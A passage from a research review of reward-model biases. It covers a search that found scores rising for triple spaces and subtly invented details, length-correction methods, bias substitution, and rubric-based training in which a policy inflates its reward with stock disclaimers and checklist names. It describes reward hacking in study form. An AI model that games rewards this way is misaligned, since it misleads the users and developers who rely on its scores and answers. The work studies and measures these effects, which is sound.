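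One of the oddest results was that extra spaces between words raised the score by 0.91 points. The search reached this attribute from a typo in a sampled answer, which led the proposer to suggest typing errors. Adding those lowered the score by 0.40 points, and a variation, repeated words, lowered it by 0.76. Extra spaces came next, followed by triple spaces. A single round of proposals might have missed this preference. Five rounds seemed to work better than one with the same number of attributes, but Wang and colleagues ran that comparison only once.

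When thousands of attributes are tested, some will pass by chance. The best candidates therefore had to pass again on new prompts, with edits by three different language models and a correction for the number of candidates. Wang and colleagues then removed duplicates and attributes that people wouldn't mind, and measured the remaining 17 on a third set of prompts.

### Which discoveries add content

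The 17 candidates came from only 7 of the 20 topics. On the final test, 10 of them significantly raised the reward model's score and significantly reduced the judge's preference for the response. The ranges below show the results across the three editing models.

| Attribute | What it adds | Change in score | Judge prefers edited version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggest a mental health professional if the topic is distressing | Advice | +2.46 to +3.20 | 17–26% |
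| Explain technical or abstract terms in brackets | Detail, often redundant | +1.47 to +2.16 | 26–39% |
| Add a checklist for reporting unethical behaviour | Extra deliverable | +0.58 to +2.07 | 12–33% |
| Describe mistakes that lead to getting caught | Information, possibly harmful | +0.12 to +1.87 | 21–57% |
| Encourage the user to gather evidence for a conspiracy theory | Advice | −0.17 to +2.08 | 11–55% |
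| Quote a named official without a citation | Unsupported evidence | +1.10 to +1.29 | 8–18% |
| Open with a claim to be objective | Stock disclaimer | +1.16 to +1.33 | 36–41% |
| Claim to learn continuously | Doubtful claim about itself | +0.57 to +0.95 | 11–12% |
| Praise vigilance as responsible scepticism | Reassurance | +0.24 to +1.05 | 9–36% |
| Put triple spaces between words | Nothing | +1.00 to +1.27 | 2% |

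Only the triple spaces leave the words unchanged. The search found them on questions about politics, where they raised the score by 1.2 points, which corresponds to a 77% chance of being preferred under the Bradley–Terry model. On other topics, the effect ranged from +2.37 for conspiracy theories to −3.68 for workplace emails, and was −2.20 for Python debugging. The average over the 20 topics is 0.07 points, so a test on an even mix of them could easily have missed the effect.

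The bracketed explanations are close to padding. In one printed example, the edit explained "a computer program" as "software algorithm". In another, it added brackets even though the user had asked for a short answer.

The advice and the checklist are better examples of added content, but the starting answers were often bare refusals. One edit expanded "I can't help with that" from 5 words to 18 by suggesting a mental health professional. The instruction to preserve length evidently didn't work there, and a reward model might give a higher score to almost any polite addition to such a short refusal. Without a padded version for comparison, the effect of the added content can't be separated from the effect of the added length.

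Two candidates that did not count as biases are more relevant to unrequested additions. One was offering a silent or natural-sound version of every idea when the user asked for TikTok ideas. This raised the reward model's score by 3.06, 2.01 or 0.01, depending on which model made the edit. The reward model's preference was statistically significant, but the judge chose the edited version 42% to 51% of the time, which is close to an even split.

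The other candidate added a "Notes" section to each docstring, listing assumptions and the edge cases the code handles. This resembles the docstring in version (c) of the ratings function because it describes edge cases without handling any new ones. The score rose by 0.77, 0.56 and 0.26 points. The effect was not significant after correction for 17 candidates, though it would have been if Wang and colleagues had tested this attribute alone. This is weak evidence that this reward model favours fuller documentation.

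They also followed up on the invented quotations by testing an attribute they wrote themselves. The prompts asked about plausible events that never happened, and the edits added specific, subtly false details about them. The reward model's score rose by 2.52 points (95% confidence interval 2.01 to 3.03), while the judge preferred the edited version only 15.6% of the time. The editing models were told to keep the length similar and not to turn a refusal into an answer. If they complied, neither length nor a switch from refusing to answering explains the increase, and the reward model was probably responding to the added details. The answers became less correct, so this is not coverage bias as defined here, but a model that gives higher scores for invented details may well do the same for unnecessary true ones.

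### What this search could not find

The definition of a bias excludes additions that the judge prefers. If Claude Sonnet 4.5 favors extra sections as the reward model does, the search discards them, even though users might not want them. Wang and colleagues also discouraged the proposer from suggesting attributes that would require major changes to a response, such as adding the command-line tool in version (e). One of the 20 topics was requests for simple web pages, a natural place to look for unrequested features, and no bias from it survived. Given these restrictions, that is little evidence that such features don't affect the reward model's scores.

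The proposer is also limited by the sampled answers it is given. Wang and colleagues planted artificial preferences in a reward model's scores and checked whether the proposer identified them. It did best when some of the answers had the attribute and others lacked it. If none of the six models adds a tool to a short function, the proposer would have to suggest that attribute without an example. Later variations can introduce new ideas, as they did with the triple spaces, but they start from the ideas kept in earlier rounds.

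Testing on fresh prompts reduces the risk of chance findings, but the results could still depend on how the editing models write. GPT-5 mini made all the edits during the search, and on the final test its edits produced the largest increase for 12 of the 17 candidates, when about 6 would be expected if the three editors were interchangeable. The search may have selected attributes partly for the way GPT-5 mini writes them, or GPT-5 mini may edit more heavily. The comparison was also usually between an original and a single rewrite, which RATE was designed to avoid. Using three editors helps only if their edits don't share the same side effects. All the findings concern one reward model, so another might have none of these preferences.

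### Explaining individual scores

*RewardExplainer* uses a small language model to explain a reward model's individual decisions. This explainer reads a prompt with two answers and writes short explanations of why the reward model scored one higher. Another language model tests each explanation by editing the answers. It adds the described behaviour to the lower-scored answer, which should raise the score, and removes it from the higher-scored answer, which should lower the score. The researchers then trained the explainer to favour explanations that passed both tests.

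To look for biases in a reward model called RM-Mistral-7B, they took 50 pairs of answers. They kept an explanation only if it passed both tests and the reward model had disagreed with the human preference for that pair. GPT-5.5 grouped and filtered the remaining explanations, which left six candidate mechanisms:

- padding that repeats the same content;
- more formal or technical wording;
- restating the user's context;
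- adding related applications or use cases beyond the task;
- more assertive wording;
- precise statements of uncertainty.

The first and fourth mechanisms correspond closely to length bias and coverage bias. The paper illustrates both with the answer that a model's accuracy should be around 70%. The padded version repeats this, while the broadened version adds that precision and recall are also worth considering. The broadened version keeps the original answer intact, unlike the vague overviews in Bharadwaj and colleagues' study. But *RewardExplainer* does not report how much any of the six mechanisms changed the score, so it doesn't show which of these two matters more.

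The two-edit test is useful because convincing explanations are often wrong. For RM-Mistral-7B, a judge shown only an explanation and the two answers could pick the higher-scored answer 87% to 88% of the time. But only 43% to 45% of the explanations passed the two-edit test. Many evidently described a real difference between the answers that had little effect on the score.

Passing both tests is still weak evidence, because any change in the right direction counts, however small. Edits that moved scores up or down at random would pass both a quarter of the time. Irrelevant edits could pass more often than that, since a language model's rewriting may improve a poor answer and damage a good one regardless of the explanation. *RewardExplainer* compares the quality of its edits with that of random edits, but does not report how often the random ones pass.

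The tests also can't show that an explanation accounts for the original gap. One prompt asked whether a cheetah, an elephant and a rabbit are predators or prey. RM-Mistral-7B scored a labelled list above a one-sentence answer. Adding context to the sentence raised its score by 0.74 points, and removing context from the list lowered its score by 1.03. But the explanation that the list scored higher because it used labels or bullet points also passed, with changes of +1.21 and −0.78. The two answers also disagreed about whether an elephant is prey, so correctness wasn't held constant.

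Coverage is also hard to test because the instruction for adding a behaviour forbids new facts, examples or task-relevant information. An editor can hardly add another use case without breaking that rule, so it is unclear what a successful test of the fourth mechanism involved. The human disagreement also doesn't show that people disliked the extra use cases, because they were comparing whole answers and may have rejected one for an error elsewhere.

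A broader summary of RM-Mistral-7B's preferences, based on 100 other pairs, lists 15 patterns, including preferences both for and against added content. One pattern is a preference for wider background and applications, another is an occasional preference for long explanations with little new information, and a third is a preference for plain answers without digressions. These could all be true for different prompts, as the results for list formatting suggest. A single average for added content would then be misleading.

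### Cues in the labels of RewardBench 2

The Skywork model ranked first on RewardBench 2 when Wang and colleagues tested it, so a high benchmark score doesn't rule out odd preferences. The benchmark's labels may also favour some simple writing habits. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) searched these labels for surface patterns that predict which answers are marked as better. GPT-4o proposed each pattern as a short piece of code that returns true or false, for example by checking whether an answer has more than 300 words. The researchers then tested how strongly each pattern was associated with chosen or rejected answers and repeated the test on held-out data.

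This analysis used no reward model, so the results describe only the test data. The clearest cues came from Focus, a part of the benchmark about keeping to the user's question. Answers of more than 300 words were rejected 82% of the time, compared with about 42% for shorter answers, as implied by the odds ratio of 6.39. Having more than three bullet points predicted rejection about as strongly, with an odds ratio of 6.11.

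In the Ties part, answers much longer than the prompt were also more likely to be wrong (odds ratio 2.0). In the part on factual accuracy, answers with section headings were more likely to be the chosen ones (odds ratio 2.83). In the part on precise instruction-following, none of the 95 candidate patterns held up.

Ravuru and Srivastava present several of these patterns as known reward-model biases, including the link between length and reward that Singhal and colleagues found, but the labels in Focus and Ties favour shorter answers. A reward model that gave long answers lower scores would do well on Focus without assessing their relevance. One with a strong coverage bias would probably do badly. Choosing reward models by their Focus scores could therefore favour models that penalise added content in general, even when it is useful.

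Ravuru and Srivastava did not test whether any reward model relies on these cues. They ran that test in their main experiments, on classifiers that judge how two sentences are related. They found ten cues in the classifiers' training data, then edited them out of examples to see which ones the classifiers relied on. BERT relied on nine of the ten, but RoBERTa relied on only six.

Counting words and bullets also doesn't show whether the user needed the extra content. The long answers in Focus may have been rejected because their extra points were off topic, or the method used to produce the rejected answers may have happened to make them longer.

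## What remains after the length signal is removed

If a reward model scores added content higher only because it makes a response longer, correcting the scores for length should remove the difference. In the invented scores given earlier for the ratings function, a docstring added 0.9 points and padding of the same length added 0.3, so a perfect correction for length would leave the docstring a bonus of 0.6. Real corrections are harder to interpret because they estimate the effect of length from responses in which longer text usually contains more information, so they can also subtract some of the value of the content.

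### Subtracting the part that length predicts

Residualization predicts a score from surface features and subtracts the prediction:

s_adj(x) = s(x) − ĝ(φ(x))

Here s(x) is the reward model's score for response x, φ(x) is a list of features such as character count, and ĝ is a regression that predicts scores from those features. In their code audit, Weon and Kang divided the programming problems into five groups and predicted each group's scores with a regression fitted to the other four, so no program's own score affected the amount subtracted from it.

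Before any correction, the docstring and comments in the main test raised the smaller reward model's score on correct code by an average of 0.083 points. After a correction for character count alone, the average increase was 0.620 points. On buggy code, the increase grew from 0.154 to 0.682 points.

Subtraction could enlarge the effect only if the regression predicted lower scores for longer programs. The cubes example gained 270 characters. If that is typical, the increase of 0.537 points implies a predicted penalty of about 0.2 points per 100 characters. Weon and Kang attribute the failure to the reward model penalising a single bare comment but rewarding the longer docstring, which no single slope can fit. However, within one problem the longest version had the highest average score, which should produce an upward slope. The downward slope therefore probably comes from differences between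 problems, with longer solutions to some problems scoring lower than shorter solutions to others. Such a slope does not measure the effect of adding text to one program.

More flexible length corrections also failed. A smooth curve left the docstring effect at 0.477, and a set of decision trees left it at 0.334. A curve that could only rise with length subtracted almost nothing and left the effect at 0.084.

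Weon and Kang then corrected the scores using nine formatting features, including the number of comments, line lengths and whether the program had a docstring. This reduced the effect on correct code to −0.041 points (95% confidence interval −0.110 to 0.031) and on buggy code to 0.035. The correction worked only when it included information about the kind of text, so length alone did not explain the average bonus.

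Correcting for length changed the average effect of comments far more than it changed the variation between problems. The new confidence interval is almost as wide as the old one, so the effect still had a standard deviation of about 0.7 points across problems. After the correction, the terse correct program outscored the commented buggy one on 58.6% of problems, up from 50.7% but still well below the 75.2% for correct programs when both had the same format.

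The correction also worked badly on other ways of adding comments. The table shows the average effect on correct code before correction, after a correction fitted to the main test, and after one fitted to the three other kinds of addition.

| Addition | Uncorrected | Fitted to main test | Fitted to other three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main test: docstring, comments and closing comment line | +0.083 | −0.041 | −0.144 |
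| Comment above the function, docstring listing arguments, comment before the return | −0.159 | +0.195 | −0.049 |
| Comment at the end of every statement | −1.150 | −0.185 | −0.200 |
| Docstring at the top of the file and blank lines | −0.340 | −0.695 | −0.574 |

The correction fitted to the main test turned one penalty into a bonus and doubled another. Fitting it to more styles helped only in some cases. In practice, the correction added or subtracted an amount that depended on formatting style and was almost the same for correct and buggy programs.

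A command-line tool like the one in version (e) would be even harder to correct for, because none of the nine features distinguishes a requested tool from an unrequested one, or a working tool from an unrelated function with the same structure.

### How subtraction can remove quality

The scorer invented earlier to show how correctness can produce a length correlation gave 3 points to every correct answer and 1 to every incorrect one. It had no length bias. But the correct answers were longer on average, so a regression on length finds a slope of 0.022 points per token. Subtracting the predicted difference from the average length of 90 tokens has this result:

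| Answer | Length (tokens) | Original score | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect, shortest | 40 | 1 | 2.11 |
| Correct, longest | 140 | 3 | 1.89 |

The correction has made a perfect scorer score a wrong answer higher than a right one. The adjusted scores have no correlation with length, so the correction would pass a check of that correlation alone.

Weon and Kang describe the general problem with a simple model. Let c be the true quality of a response, a a surface feature such as length, and ρ the correlation between them. The original score is s = γc + βa + ε, where γ is the weight on quality, β the weight on the feature and ε random noise. With c and a on a standard scale, residualization gives:

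s_adj = γ(c − ρa) + ε

The correction removes both βa, the bias, and γρa, the part of quality that correlates with the feature. In one simulation, the feature had no direct effect on the original score (β = 0), but its correlation with quality was 0.8. The correction lowered the chance that a good response outscored a bad one from 97.3% to 74.8%. In another simulation, with β = 1.2, the correction helped when the correlation was below about 0.49 and did harm above that. The break-even point depends on the simulation's settings, and developers usually can't measure the correlation between length and true quality in their own data.

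Weon and Kang found a similar result with real code. They used three LLM judges that could distinguish correct from buggy programs and showed no overall dependence on comments. They then selected programs so that correct ones were increasingly likely to have comments and buggy ones to lack them. When every correct program had comments and no buggy one did, residualization made the judges rank the correct program first 27 to 33 percentage points less often.

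A length correction can also remove credit for coverage. If longer answers in a dataset handle more of the cases users care about, the correction will subtract some of the score they deserve for doing so. Version (d) of the ratings function, which handles an empty list, could lose its bonus this way.

### Length corrections on RM-Bench

Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, tested three corrections that need no retraining. The first subtracts 0.001 points from the score for each character. The second, locally weighted regression, fits a flexible curve of score against length and subtracts it. The third, their own method, identifies neurons in the reward model whose activity rises or falls with any of five surface features: length, number of paragraphs, word overlap with the prompt, exclamation marks and bold text.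 It then replaces the activity of these neurons, under 2% of the total, with their median values.

They used RM-Bench, in which the correct response has the fuller style in the easy comparisons and the plainer style in the hard ones. As before, the last column below estimates how often the fuller response scores higher, so 50% means no preference.

| Reward model and correction | Easy | Hard | Overall accuracy | Fuller response scores higher |
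|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX, uncorrected | 88.4% | 49.8% | 71.3% | 69.3% |
| FsfairX, penalty per character | 82.4% | 59.6% | 73.0% | 61.4% |
| FsfairX, locally weighted regression | 59.6% | 80.1% | 71.3% | 39.8% |
| FsfairX, neuron edit | 89.0% | 49.0% | 71.2% | 70.0% |
| GRM-gemma2-2B, uncorrected | 86.7% | 45.7% | 68.0% | 70.5% |
| GRM-gemma2-2B, penalty per character | 84.0% | 51.3% | 68.9% | 66.4% |
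| GRM-gemma2-2B, locally weighted regression | 69.5% | 67.0% | 68.9% | 51.3% |
| GRM-gemma2-2B, neuron edit | 86.2% | 47.6% | 68.6% | 69.3% |

With the per-character penalty, both reward models still favour the fuller response. This remaining preference could come from the extra content, the Markdown formatting or a penalty that is too small. With locally weighted regression, GRM becomes almost neutral, while FsfairX starts to favour the plainer response. The same reward model could therefore appear biased towards fuller responses or against them, depending on how length is corrected for.

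Overall accuracy hardly shows this reversal. Locally weighted regression raises FsfairX's accuracy by 30 points on the hard comparisons and lowers it by 29 on the easy ones, so its overall accuracy stays at 71.3%. RM-Bench's fuller responses are usually much longer than its plain ones, so removing all of the score that length predicts probably also removes much of the reward for their content.

Shinoda and colleagues present their neuron edit as a way to avoid this trade-off. On RM-Bench, it avoids the trade-off mainly because it changes very little. The preference for fuller responses shifts by about one percentage point in each model, and for FsfairX it shifts in the wrong direction.

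### Removing a verbosity direction from the activations

*One Bias After Another* looks for a direction that corresponds to verbosity in a reward model's activations, the internal numbers from which it calculates a score. The researchers took the concise and verbose correct solutions from their grade-school maths test, recorded the final-layer activations h at the last token, and calculated the difference between the two averages:

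p = (mean of h for verbose − mean of h for concise) / length of that difference

They then removed the component of each response's activations that lies along this direction:

h_null = h − (p·h)p

Many reward models calculate the score as a weighted sum of these activations, r = w·h + b. Removing the direction changes the score to r − (p·h)(w·p), where p·h measures the response's verbosity as represented in the model's activations and w·p is the weight the model gives to verbosity. If p·h is 10 units higher for a verbose response than for a concise one and w·p is 0.05, the correction reduces the verbose response's advantage by half a point. If w·p is negative, because the model penalises verbosity, the same correction adds points. This is residualization with a feature from inside the model instead of a character count.

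In the maths test, the correction greatly reduced DeBERTa's strong preference for verbose solutions. The newer models had been worse at identifying correct solutions when they were verbose, and the correction narrowed that gap without lowering their accuracy on concise solutions. It also did not significantly reduce accuracy on RewardBench 2. For DeBERTa, though, reducing the preference lowers accuracy on verbose solutions towards the 49.5% it scored on concise ones, which is no better than chance.

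Removing the direction p closed the gap, but this doesn't show whether length or coverage caused it, because the verbose solutions contained extra explanation, context and detail as well as extra words. p averages all these differences, so removing it may remove any of them. A more informative test would calculate the direction from answers with and without padding, remove it, and check whether adding an edge case still changed the score. If it did, that would be much better evidence of coverage bias.

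A newer method chooses among several such corrections. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BIASREDUCER*, learn signals for attributes such as length, confidence and agreement with the user, and find the direction C in the activations that varies with each one. They leave the activations alone and edit the weights w that turn them into a score:

w′ = w − λ × [(w·C) / (C·C)] × C

With λ = 1, this removes the score's dependence on that direction entirely, and smaller values remove part of it. The published formula also adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. For each attribute, the method uses the λ that changes scores most without lowering accuracy on ordinary preference pairs by more than a set amount. On a new dataset, it corrects for the attributes that seem to affect scores most there. This step doesn't require data on which responses people preferred.

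Across five reward models, the version that combines several corrections raised accuracy by an average of 8.3 points on RM-Bench's hard comparisons and by 18.0 points on Arena-StyleConflict, a set of human preferences that conflict with style. These gains are hard to interpret alone because a correction can also raise accuracy by reversing a model's preference. Locally weighted regression gained 30 points on the hard comparisons for FsfairX this way. The limit on lost accuracy should make so large a reversal less likely, but ruling it out would require results on easy comparisons. The attributes also have to be defined in advance, and unrequested features would need their own signal.

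### Pairs that separate content from length

Researchers can retrain reward models on examples in which length and content vary separately. Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*, used GPT-4o-mini to create two kinds of pairs. In content-fixed pairs, both versions have the same meaning, but one is longer because of filler, repetition or wordier phrasing. Length-fixed pairs have similar lengths, but GPT-4o-mini changed the content by removing details, elaborating or substituting other information.

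This design is the closest match to the definitions of length bias and coverage bias given earlier. The score difference within a content-fixed pair measures the effect of length, and the difference within a length-fixed pair measures the effect of coverage. The rewritten answers and maths solutions discussed earlier mostly show only the combined effect. Scoring both kinds of pairs with a current reward model would separate the two effects, provided the added content was true. Kim and colleagues used their pairs mainly to find and correct biased judgements, and their main results don't give the two score differences. Their length-fixed pairs also vary in factual accuracy, so correctness isn't held fixed. Two responses count as similar in length if they fall into the same one of five length bands, so their lengths can still differ somewhat.

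The study began with 50,000 preference pairs in which the longer response was preferred, and produced about 945,000 edited comparisons. A classifier checked whether each edit had preserved or changed the meaning as intended, and rejected about 1% of them. To find length bias, the study altered the length of one response at a time and checked whether a reference reward model changed its preference. For 47.4% of the original pairs, the preference changed in more than half of the comparisons. This figure isn't a general rate of length bias, because the sample contained only pairs in which the longer response was preferred.

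Kim and colleagues retrained the reward model on the comparisons that had flipped. When the model preferred a long answer A to a shorter answer B, but preferred B once A was cut to B's length, they trained it to prefer B to the shortened A. They also trained it to prefer the original A to a version with worse content and about the same length.

The first kind of example discourages a preference for length, but the second can encourage a preference for coverage. If the worse version of A replaces a detail with filler, the reward model learns to score a detail above the same amount of padding. It would then be right to favour the handling of empty lists in version (d), but it could also favour the command-line tool in (e), because nothing in the training distinguishes useful details from unnecessary ones.

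The researchers tested the result on pairs from Chatbot Arena in which people preferred a clearly shorter response. The original reward model scored the shorter response higher in only 24.9% of pairs, and the fully retrained version did so in 49.3%, which is about chance. On the first version of RewardBench, where chance is also about 50%, average accuracy was 48.6% before retraining and 50.6% after. When the researchers retrained only a small set of added weights instead of the whole model, it scored the shorter Chatbot Arena response higher in 24.8% of pairs, almost the same as the original.

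These figures suggest that the reward model lost its preference for length without becoming much better at identifying good answers. The results from reinforcement learning are more encouraging. A policy trained with the original reward model beat Llama-2-7B-chat in 28.5% of comparisons on AlpacaEval, while one trained with the retrained model won 32.6% with answers only 55% as long. After AlpacaEval's adjustment for length, the rates were 19.0% and 37.2%. Shorter answers alone can't explain the improvement, because a policy trained with another length correction wrote slightly shorter ones and won only 11.3%. The retrained reward model must have had some useful preference about content, even though the earlier figures barely show it.

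Bharadwaj and colleagues also retrained reward models on edited answers, but they added an unwanted attribute only to the rejected response in a preference pair. Average miscalibration, the share of pairs on which the reward models disagreed with the human majority, fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. Most of that improvement came from two attributes.

| Attribute | Change in miscalibration (percentage points) |
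|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 |
| Jargon | −17.1 |
| Length | −3.4 |
| Agreement with the user | +3.8 |
| List-like structure | +4.7 |

The small change for length is surprising, because the training explicitly used verbose answers as the rejected examples. With 89 length pairs, a change of 3.4 points is about three pairs per reward model. The human majorities were narrow, which may limit how much agreement with them could improve. The models may also have learned to score verbose answers lower in general, which would correct some judgements and make others wrong.

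The vague answers were about as long as the specific ones, so the large improvement on them can't come from removing a length bonus. The improvement suggests that training can reduce a reward model's preference for mentioning many topics without developing them. But the rejected answer always had the vague overview, so the models could also have learned to recognise the style of GPT-4o's overviews. Adding a well-developed but unnecessary section to an answer would test whether the models also score extra coverage lower.

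### When one bias replaces another

*Reward Bias Substitution* argues that correcting one bias can lead a policy to exploit another. Training reinforces whatever behavior raises the policy's reward. If developers remove the reward for length, a bonus for confident language or extra features may become the easiest one left to exploit.

The paper tests this by training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with a recent Skywork reward model. The reward was the Skywork score minus λ points per 100 tokens, with four training runs each at λ = 0, 4 and 8. The table compares the average results with no penalty (λ = 0) and with the largest penalty (λ = 8).

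| Measure | No penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Response length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a correct answer has higher stated confidence than an incorrect one | 72% | 65% |
| Accuracy on open-ended factual questions (TriviaQA) | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, nor did the policy's tendency to give way to users. Training without a length penalty left confidence and factual accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused the rise in one and the fall in the other. But it isn't clear that the policy became more confident because the reward model favours confidence. The policy could have dropped expressions of doubt simply to save tokens, and factual accuracy might have fallen because it also left out useful working. Applying the same length penalty with a reward model that has no preference for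 confidence could distinguish these explanations.

The experiment did not measure coverage, which a policy under a length penalty might lower or raise. The policy could drop useful edge cases, or it could cut explanation and use the space for another feature. The average response could be shorter in either case.

The paper also proves that no score calculated on a fixed set of test responses can always distinguish a successful correction from one that moved the bias elsewhere or removed too much. This holds even if the test includes a perfect measure of quality. The proof keeps the reward model, the correction and the test data the same, and changes only the policy that developers start from.

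The effect of a remaining bias on best-of-N sampling depends on the starting policy. Suppose a correction has removed a reward model's length bonus but left a large bonus for unrequested tools. If a policy never adds a tool, the best of its 16 answers never contains one. If another policy adds a tool to a quarter of its answers, about 99% of its sets of 16 include at least one such answer, and the reward model will usually select one. The reward model's scores on the developer's test set are the same in both cases.

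In a retest on AlpacaEval, correcting for length with locally weighted regression reduced the average size of the correlation between length and reward from 0.316 to 0.037 when the researchers pooled answers to different prompts. Among answers to the same prompt, all four newer reward models had negative correlations after the correction, and three of these correlations were stronger than before. On grade-school maths questions, all five models had positive correlations. Best-of-N selection compares only answers to the same prompt, so the pooled figure did not show the effects relevant to selection. For one reward model, the accuracy of the selected maths answers fell by 3.6 points.

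The researchers also retested removing a verbosity direction, a method some of them had developed. It improved results for four of the five reward models but lowered them in at least one setting. They also surveyed 30 published works on correcting preference biases, and none reported enough evidence to confirm a successful correction. Twelve showed better results from the trained or selected outputs but did not track whether other biases had increased.

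They recommend several checks for anyone proposing a correction:

- Run best-of-N selection or a short period of reinforcement learning, and measure quality in the resulting responses.
- Track at least length, confidence and agreement with the user, including the attributes the correction does not target.
- Repeat the test with at least two starting policies from different model families.
- Report how much the correction stretches or shrinks the scores, since the same ranking with larger gaps can push a policy further.

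Developers would have to add their own measure of coverage, such as the number of distinct cases a program handles and the number of features its user did not request. The two need separate counts because a correction that removed the command-line tool in (e) would be harmful if it also removed the handling of empty lists in (d).

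## Rewards that count the points an answer covers

Some rewards favour added content by design. In rubric-based training, an LLM judge gives a response points for each criterion it meets on the prompt's checklist. Experiments with this method show how a policy changes when developers reward it for covering more points. They can't show what trained reward models have learned, because the scorer is an LLM judge.

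### A weighted sum of criteria

Suppose a checklist has m criteria with weights w₁ to wₘ. Let sᵢ be 1 if the judge finds that the response meets criterion i, and 0 otherwise. The usual reward is:

R(x, y) = (w₁s₁ + … + wₘsₘ) / (w₁ + … + wₘ)

When all the weights are positive, this is rubric coverage, the weighted share of criteria that the response satisfies. Some checklists also include faults, such as excessive length, that lower the reward when the judge finds them.

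A checklist for the ratings function might give 10 points for the right average, 5 for handling an empty list, and 4 each for a docstring, a usage example and a note on running time. Version (a), the bare code, scores 10/27, or 0.37, and version (d), which handles the empty list, scores 15/27, or 0.56. A program that computes the wrong average but meets the other four criteria scores 17/27, or 0.63. The command-line tool in (e) earns points only if a criterion mentions it, regardless of whether the user wants a tool.

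*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a study mainly of medical advice, points out that each criterion adds a fixed amount to the score, however hard it is to meet. A reminder to drink water can raise the score as much as a correct decision about whether a patient needs emergency care. A small model may lack the clinical reasoning needed for that decision, but it can easily add the reminder to almost any answer.

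### Presence and absence in the criteria

Most checklist criteria reward a response for containing something. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to sort 12,956 criteria from RubricHub, a large collection of machine-written checklists. Presence criteria, which ask for facts, disclaimers or stylistic features, carried 90.2% of the weight. Absence criteria, which penalise errors or unwanted content, carried 8.6%. In HealthBench, a medical benchmark with checklists written by physicians, the shares were 76.1% and 22.5%. It is much harder to list every way an answer could be misleading or bloated than to list the facts it should include.

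Mahmoud and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter language model, on medical questions with a rubric reward.

| Type of criterion | Share of weight | Met before training | Met after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific statement of fact | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| List of items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| Safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| All presence criteria | 90.2% | 27.6% | 42.5% |
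| Verified correctness | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |
| Constraint on content | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |
| All absence criteria | 8.6% | 51.6% | 49.6% |

Satisfaction of presence criteria rose by 14.9 points, while satisfaction of absence criteria fell by 2.0. Safety disclaimers increased the most, perhaps because one stock sentence can meet such a criterion.

The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers to the same prompt from eight stages of training. Answers that met more presence criteria tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53) and to contain more factual claims (0.44) and more incorrect ones (0.20). However, the share of claims that were incorrect had almost no correlation with how fully an answer met the presence criteria (−0.01). The extra claims therefore seem to have been about as reliable as the rest, but an answer with more claims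 has more chances to include an error.

These are correlations, as the paper acknowledges, so they do not establish that the imbalance in the criteria caused the longer answers or the errors. Many things change together during training, and the researchers trained each configuration only once. An experiment that varied the weights of the two kinds of criteria would provide better evidence.

Three frontier models also compared the trained policy's answers with the original model's. They preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they had the checklist, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, conciseness by 2.91 and overall quality by 1.02. Some of the drop in correctness follows from the instructions, which based that rating on the number of false claims, so a long answer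 is rated lower than a short one with the same error rate. That may be the right standard for medical advice, but the lower rating doesn't imply that the claims are less reliable.

Some of the coverage a policy gains may not be real. When the much cheaper GPT-4o-mini served as the training judge, the three frontier models unanimously rejected 39% of the newly credited medical criteria early in training and 65% by the end. GPT-4o-mini often gave full credit when an answer met half of a two-part criterion or mentioned the right topic without making the required claim. With GPT-OSS-120B, the stronger judge behind the results in the table, the rejected share stayed between 15% and 21%.

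### Editing answers before training

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* includes an edit test to isolate the effect of one addition. The test changes an untrained model's answers to 300 medical prompts and recalculates the weighted-sum reward on a 100-point scale. Comparing a policy before and after training can't isolate that effect.

| Edit to a medical answer | Change in reward |
|---|---|
| Name a checklist item without analysing it | +7.3 |
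| Name only the general topic | −0.4 |
| Recommend an unnecessary high-risk test | +0.3 |
| Delete the key recommendation | −0.9 |
| Paraphrase without changing the meaning | +1.1 |

Paraphrasing an answer changes its reward by about a point, so adding the unnecessary test or deleting the advice changes the reward no more than rewording does. If the effects add up, removing an answer's main recommendation and adding the name of one checklist item would raise its reward by 6.4 points.

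Another edit added correct, relevant material that no criterion required. This is one of the closest published tests of whether unrequested content raises a reward, although the scorer is an LLM judge and the content is prose.

| Domain | Name a checklist item | Add unrequested material | Change in share passing a redundancy check after adding the material (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | +7.3 | +22.7 | −25.0 |
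| Dialogue | +2.4 | +17.9 | −33.6 |
| Writing | +1.3 | +18.9 | −37.5 |
| Science | −0.8 | +10.8 | −31.9 |

The gains are surprisingly large, given that a weighted sum can rise only when the judge changes its verdict on a criterion. The new material may have met some criteria incidentally, or the judge may have become more likely to credit points that the answer had only partly covered. Adding content that the checklist leaves out may therefore still raise the score.

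The last column comes from a different judge, which checked whether an answer contained only helpful material and avoided repetition. Many answers that gained reward failed this check. The test didn't compare the added material with padding of the same length, so the gains include any effect of length as well as content. Moving the material from the end of the answer into the main text made little difference to the reward in medicine and science.

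In science, merely naming an item didn't raise the reward because the criteria often require a derivation or a calculation. Adding the name left the reward unchanged for 195 of the 300 answers.

### Higher coverage, less appropriate advice

The paper then trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, with the weighted-sum reward and scored its medical answers on coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the score on HealthBench's criteria for each conversation. Appropriateness is the score on separate criteria that physicians agreed on, which the training did not use. These criteria test whether the answer gets the important decision right for the user, for example by stating an emergency referral clearly.

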